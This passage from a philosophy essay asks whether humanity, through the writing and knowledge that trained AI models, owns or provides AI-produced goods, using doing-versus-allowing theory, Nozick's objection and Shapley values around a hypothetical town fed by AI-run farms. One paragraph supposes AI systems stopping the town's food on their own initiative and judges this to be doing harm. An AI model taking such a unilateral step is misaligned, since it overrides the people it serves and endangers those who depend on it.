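Simon's comparison measures only society's contribution. If a worker earns 100 in a rich country and would earn 10 without its knowledge and institutions, society adds 90, as Simon said. But the job would have produced nothing without the worker, so by the same method the worker adds 100. The two contributions add up to 190, although there is only 100 to share.

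Recent proposals would give people a share without first measuring what each person contributed. Alaska has long paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to rapid economic change. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Growiec and colleagues favour a similar idea, a share in capital.

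Such a fund could be a very good policy even if the argument from contribution failed. Alaskans didn't make the oil that funds their dividend, and nobody thinks they must give the money back. The argument also fits a national fund rather badly, because a fund for American citizens would pay an American who had never written a word, but not the Brazilian novelists and Kenyan journalists whose work the models learned from.

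### What the contributors can still claim

One reply is that contributors have already been paid. Authors earned royalties when someone first bought their books, and engineers drew salaries. People who sell something cannot normally demand more when the buyer finds a better use for it, just as a farmer who sells a field usually gets no share of oil later found under it. This seems right for anyone who made a fair sale.

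The settlement doesn't cover the volunteers who wrote encyclopaedia articles and answered strangers' questions online. Many of them deliberately gave their work to the public, often under licences that let anyone reuse it. They might fairly resent a company that charges for what it made from their work, but it is hard to say they still own part of the result.

A second reply is that learning doesn't use knowledge up. A company that trains a model on old farming manuals leaves the manuals as they were. Alperovitz and Daly could answer that this helps their case, because a company that inherited most of its know-how for free can't claim to have earned all of its profits. Both points may be correct. A shopkeeper didn't invent arithmetic, but that doesn't give everyone who can add a share in the shop. Similarly, Alperovitz and Daly's argument weakens the company's claim to deserve its income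 without showing who else owns that income.

The town also needs land and power, which do get used up. Residents who own nothing could keep every farming manual and still have no land to grow food on.

Nozick raised a third difficulty, about John Locke's theory that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. He asked why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own. If I pour my can of tomato juice into the sea, do I come to own the sea, or have I just wasted my juice? Similarly, an author whose novel went into a model along with trillions of other word fragments seems to have lost the labour they put in without gaining any ownership of the model.

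The comparison is much weaker against humanity as a whole. The sea would exist without anybody's tomato juice, but a language model could not exist without human writing. If a crowd filled an empty tank with juice, one can at a time, nobody could pick out their own, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them owned any of it. They may have sold the juice or given it away first, which leads back to the reply about payment. Even if they still own the juice, this gives them a claim to the model, but the town's food also comes from fields and lorries that they may never have owned.

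### Causing, supplying, owning and giving

Arguing from "we made this possible" to "we are the provider" confuses four relations a person can have to a thing, such as a loaf of bread: causing it, supplying it, owning it and giving it. A long-dead scientist bred the wheat, so she is one of the loaf's causes. A baker supplies the loaf to a customer, who buys it, owns it and gives it to a hungry man at the door. If the customer stops bringing bread, she withdraws her own help, but if the baker runs after her and snatches the loaf back, he takes away her help, even though he made the loaf.

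In the authors' case, too, different parties stood in these relations. The *Order on Fair Use* accepts that books like the authors' helped to make Claude write well, so the authors were among the causes. Booksellers supplied the printed copies, which Anthropic then owned, but the authors kept the copyrights. Nobody gave Anthropic the books, since it bought some and pirated the rest.

In the town, people's writing and plant breeding are among the causes of the food, the AI systems do the work of supplying it, and a company may own it. To be the provider in McMahan's sense, humanity would need to do something closer to giving. It wouldn't have to intend to give, since the donor in Impoverished Village didn't either, but she owned the money. Humanity's claim lacks ownership, because being even an important cause of something doesn't by itself make you its owner. A wealth fund could give humanity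 that ownership by law.

### Three necessary parties and 20 tonnes

Measuring how much each party contributes may not identify the provider. Suppose the town's 20 tonnes of food a day depend on the AI systems' work, the company's land and lorries, and humanity's accumulated knowledge. If any one of these is missing, no food arrives.

A party's marginal contribution is what the group would lose without it. Here the town would get no food if any one party were missing, so each party's marginal contribution is all 20 tonnes. The contributions add up to 60 tonnes, although the town receives only 20.

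The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. It imagines the parties joining one after another, works out how much each adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For a party $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ parties, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the group that has already joined and $v(S)$ is the food that group can produce by itself. In the town, a party adds all 20 tonnes if it joins last and nothing otherwise. Each party joins last in two of the six orders, so each gets 20 × 2/6, or 6.67 tonnes. For Simon's worker, the same method gives society 45 of the 100, half of what Simon suggested.

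The shares now add up correctly, but they depend on how the parties are counted. Humanity could count as two parties, writers and plant breeders, if the farms need both. Or a second company could have offered the same land and lorries, which would make the first company less important.

| Parties | Humanity's marginal contribution | Humanity's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems, one company, humanity | 20 tonnes | 6.67 tonnes |
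| AI systems, one company, writers, plant breeders | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes (5 each) |
| AI systems, two interchangeable companies, humanity | 20 tonnes | 8.33 tonnes |

Humanity's share rose by half between the first row and the second because people were divided into two kinds, although nothing changed on the farms. At the other extreme, an individual author's marginal contribution is close to zero, since the model would have been about as good without any one book, though all the authors together may have contributed a great deal.

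Neither measure can identify the provider, because neither depends on who owns the food or who may decide where it goes. If the company had stolen the fields from the residents, its marginal contribution would still be 20 tonnes. Sunlight is necessary too, and would have a Shapley value of five tonnes if it were counted as a fourth party. These figures might help a government decide how to divide the profits. But a Shapley value of 6.67 tonnes doesn't entitle a party to take that much food from the town and call it withdrawing its own help.

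### What humanity could withdraw

Neither McMahan nor Woollard discusses a provider like humanity, so the verdicts here are inferences. If humanity is the provider, AI systems that cut off the food on their own initiative resemble the intruder at the respirator and do harm, even though they had been doing all the work. The same is true of a company that stops the lorries for its own profit, unless humanity had somehow left that decision to it.

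It is less obvious that humanity would merely be allowing the hunger if it stopped the supply. Under McMahan's test, a provider who removes a barrier that is both operative and self-sustaining does not merely allow the harm. The old books and crop varieties need no further work from the people who produced them. Unlike the respirator, the knowledge inside the town's network doesn't tie up its provider's resources, since everyone else can go on using it. A government that erased the network's models in humanity's name would be like a firefighter pulling away a self-standing net that already held someone. Because knowledge isn't used up, humanity has a weaker claim to be paid and also lacks the usual excuse for withdrawing.

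A critic could rightly object that knowledge alone doesn't feed the town. Somebody has to devote land and power to it every day, so that part of the supply isn't self-sustaining. But then the provider of tomorrow's food is whoever gives up other uses of the land, and having written the books doesn't put humanity in that position. Humanity would be in that position if it owned the farms through a wealth fund. If the land could earn an extra 90,000 credits a day in another use, the fund's members would forgo that income by feeding the town, and on McMahan's test they would merely be allowing the hunger if they stopped the deliveries. So a fund would give humanity a much better claim to be the provider, along with a power to withdraw the supply that it didn't have from writing the books.

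### The dead, and those who would act for everyone

Most of the people who contributed to human knowledge are dead, but the dead can still be providers in some cases. Suppose McMahan's donor leaves her money in trust for the village and then dies. The villagers still live on her money, and it seems natural to say that she provides for them. Her trustees may stop the payments only as far as her will allows, and they do harm if they stop them to spend the money on themselves. The villagers are, if anything, safer than when she was alive, because she can no longer change her mind.

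Few of the dead left anything like a will for humanity's knowledge. Whoever first saved the best wheat for seed wasn't setting it aside for the town. Even authors who wrote wills can't control their books forever, because copyright generally ends 70 years after the author's death. Literary estates can claim money from the Anthropic settlement, but they do so as current copyright owners. For the most part, the dead are causes of the town's food, like the wheat scientist, and only the living could be its providers.

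The living have a different problem, because humanity has no way of deciding anything as a body. The companies that List describes can act because they have procedures for reaching a decision. Lacking such procedures need not prevent humanity from providing. If 1,000 strangers each drop ten credits into a collection box for a village, they provide 10,000 credits together without having met. But they can't easily withdraw the credits together. One of them might ask for his ten credits back, but if he takes the whole box, he also takes 9,990 credits that other people gave.

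A government that stopped the town's food on humanity's behalf would be in much the same position. Even unanimous American support would represent only about 4% of the world's people. A worldwide vote would have more authority, but the town's residents would be among the voters and would presumably vote against it. If a majority has the same authority as McMahan's team of firefighters, it might be entitled to send the town's food to a larger starving town. It would be much harder to justify closing the farms so that everyone else could collect a slightly larger dividend.

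Equal ownership would also give the residents a claim of their own, though mostly to farms other than the ones that feed them now. The 10,000 residents would own one part in 800,000 of everything in a world of eight billion people. Their share of the local network's 20 tonnes a day would be 25 grams for the whole town, but they would own the same fraction of every other food network. If the networks together produced 16 million tonnes a day, or two kilograms for each person on Earth, the town's share would be 20 tonnes a day.

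The other owners could therefore close the local farms without wronging the residents, provided that food from elsewhere arrived before the residents ran out. If they closed the farms and sent nothing, they would be keeping 20 tonnes a day that belonged to the town. On Woollard's account, that would be doing harm, no matter how large a majority voted for it.
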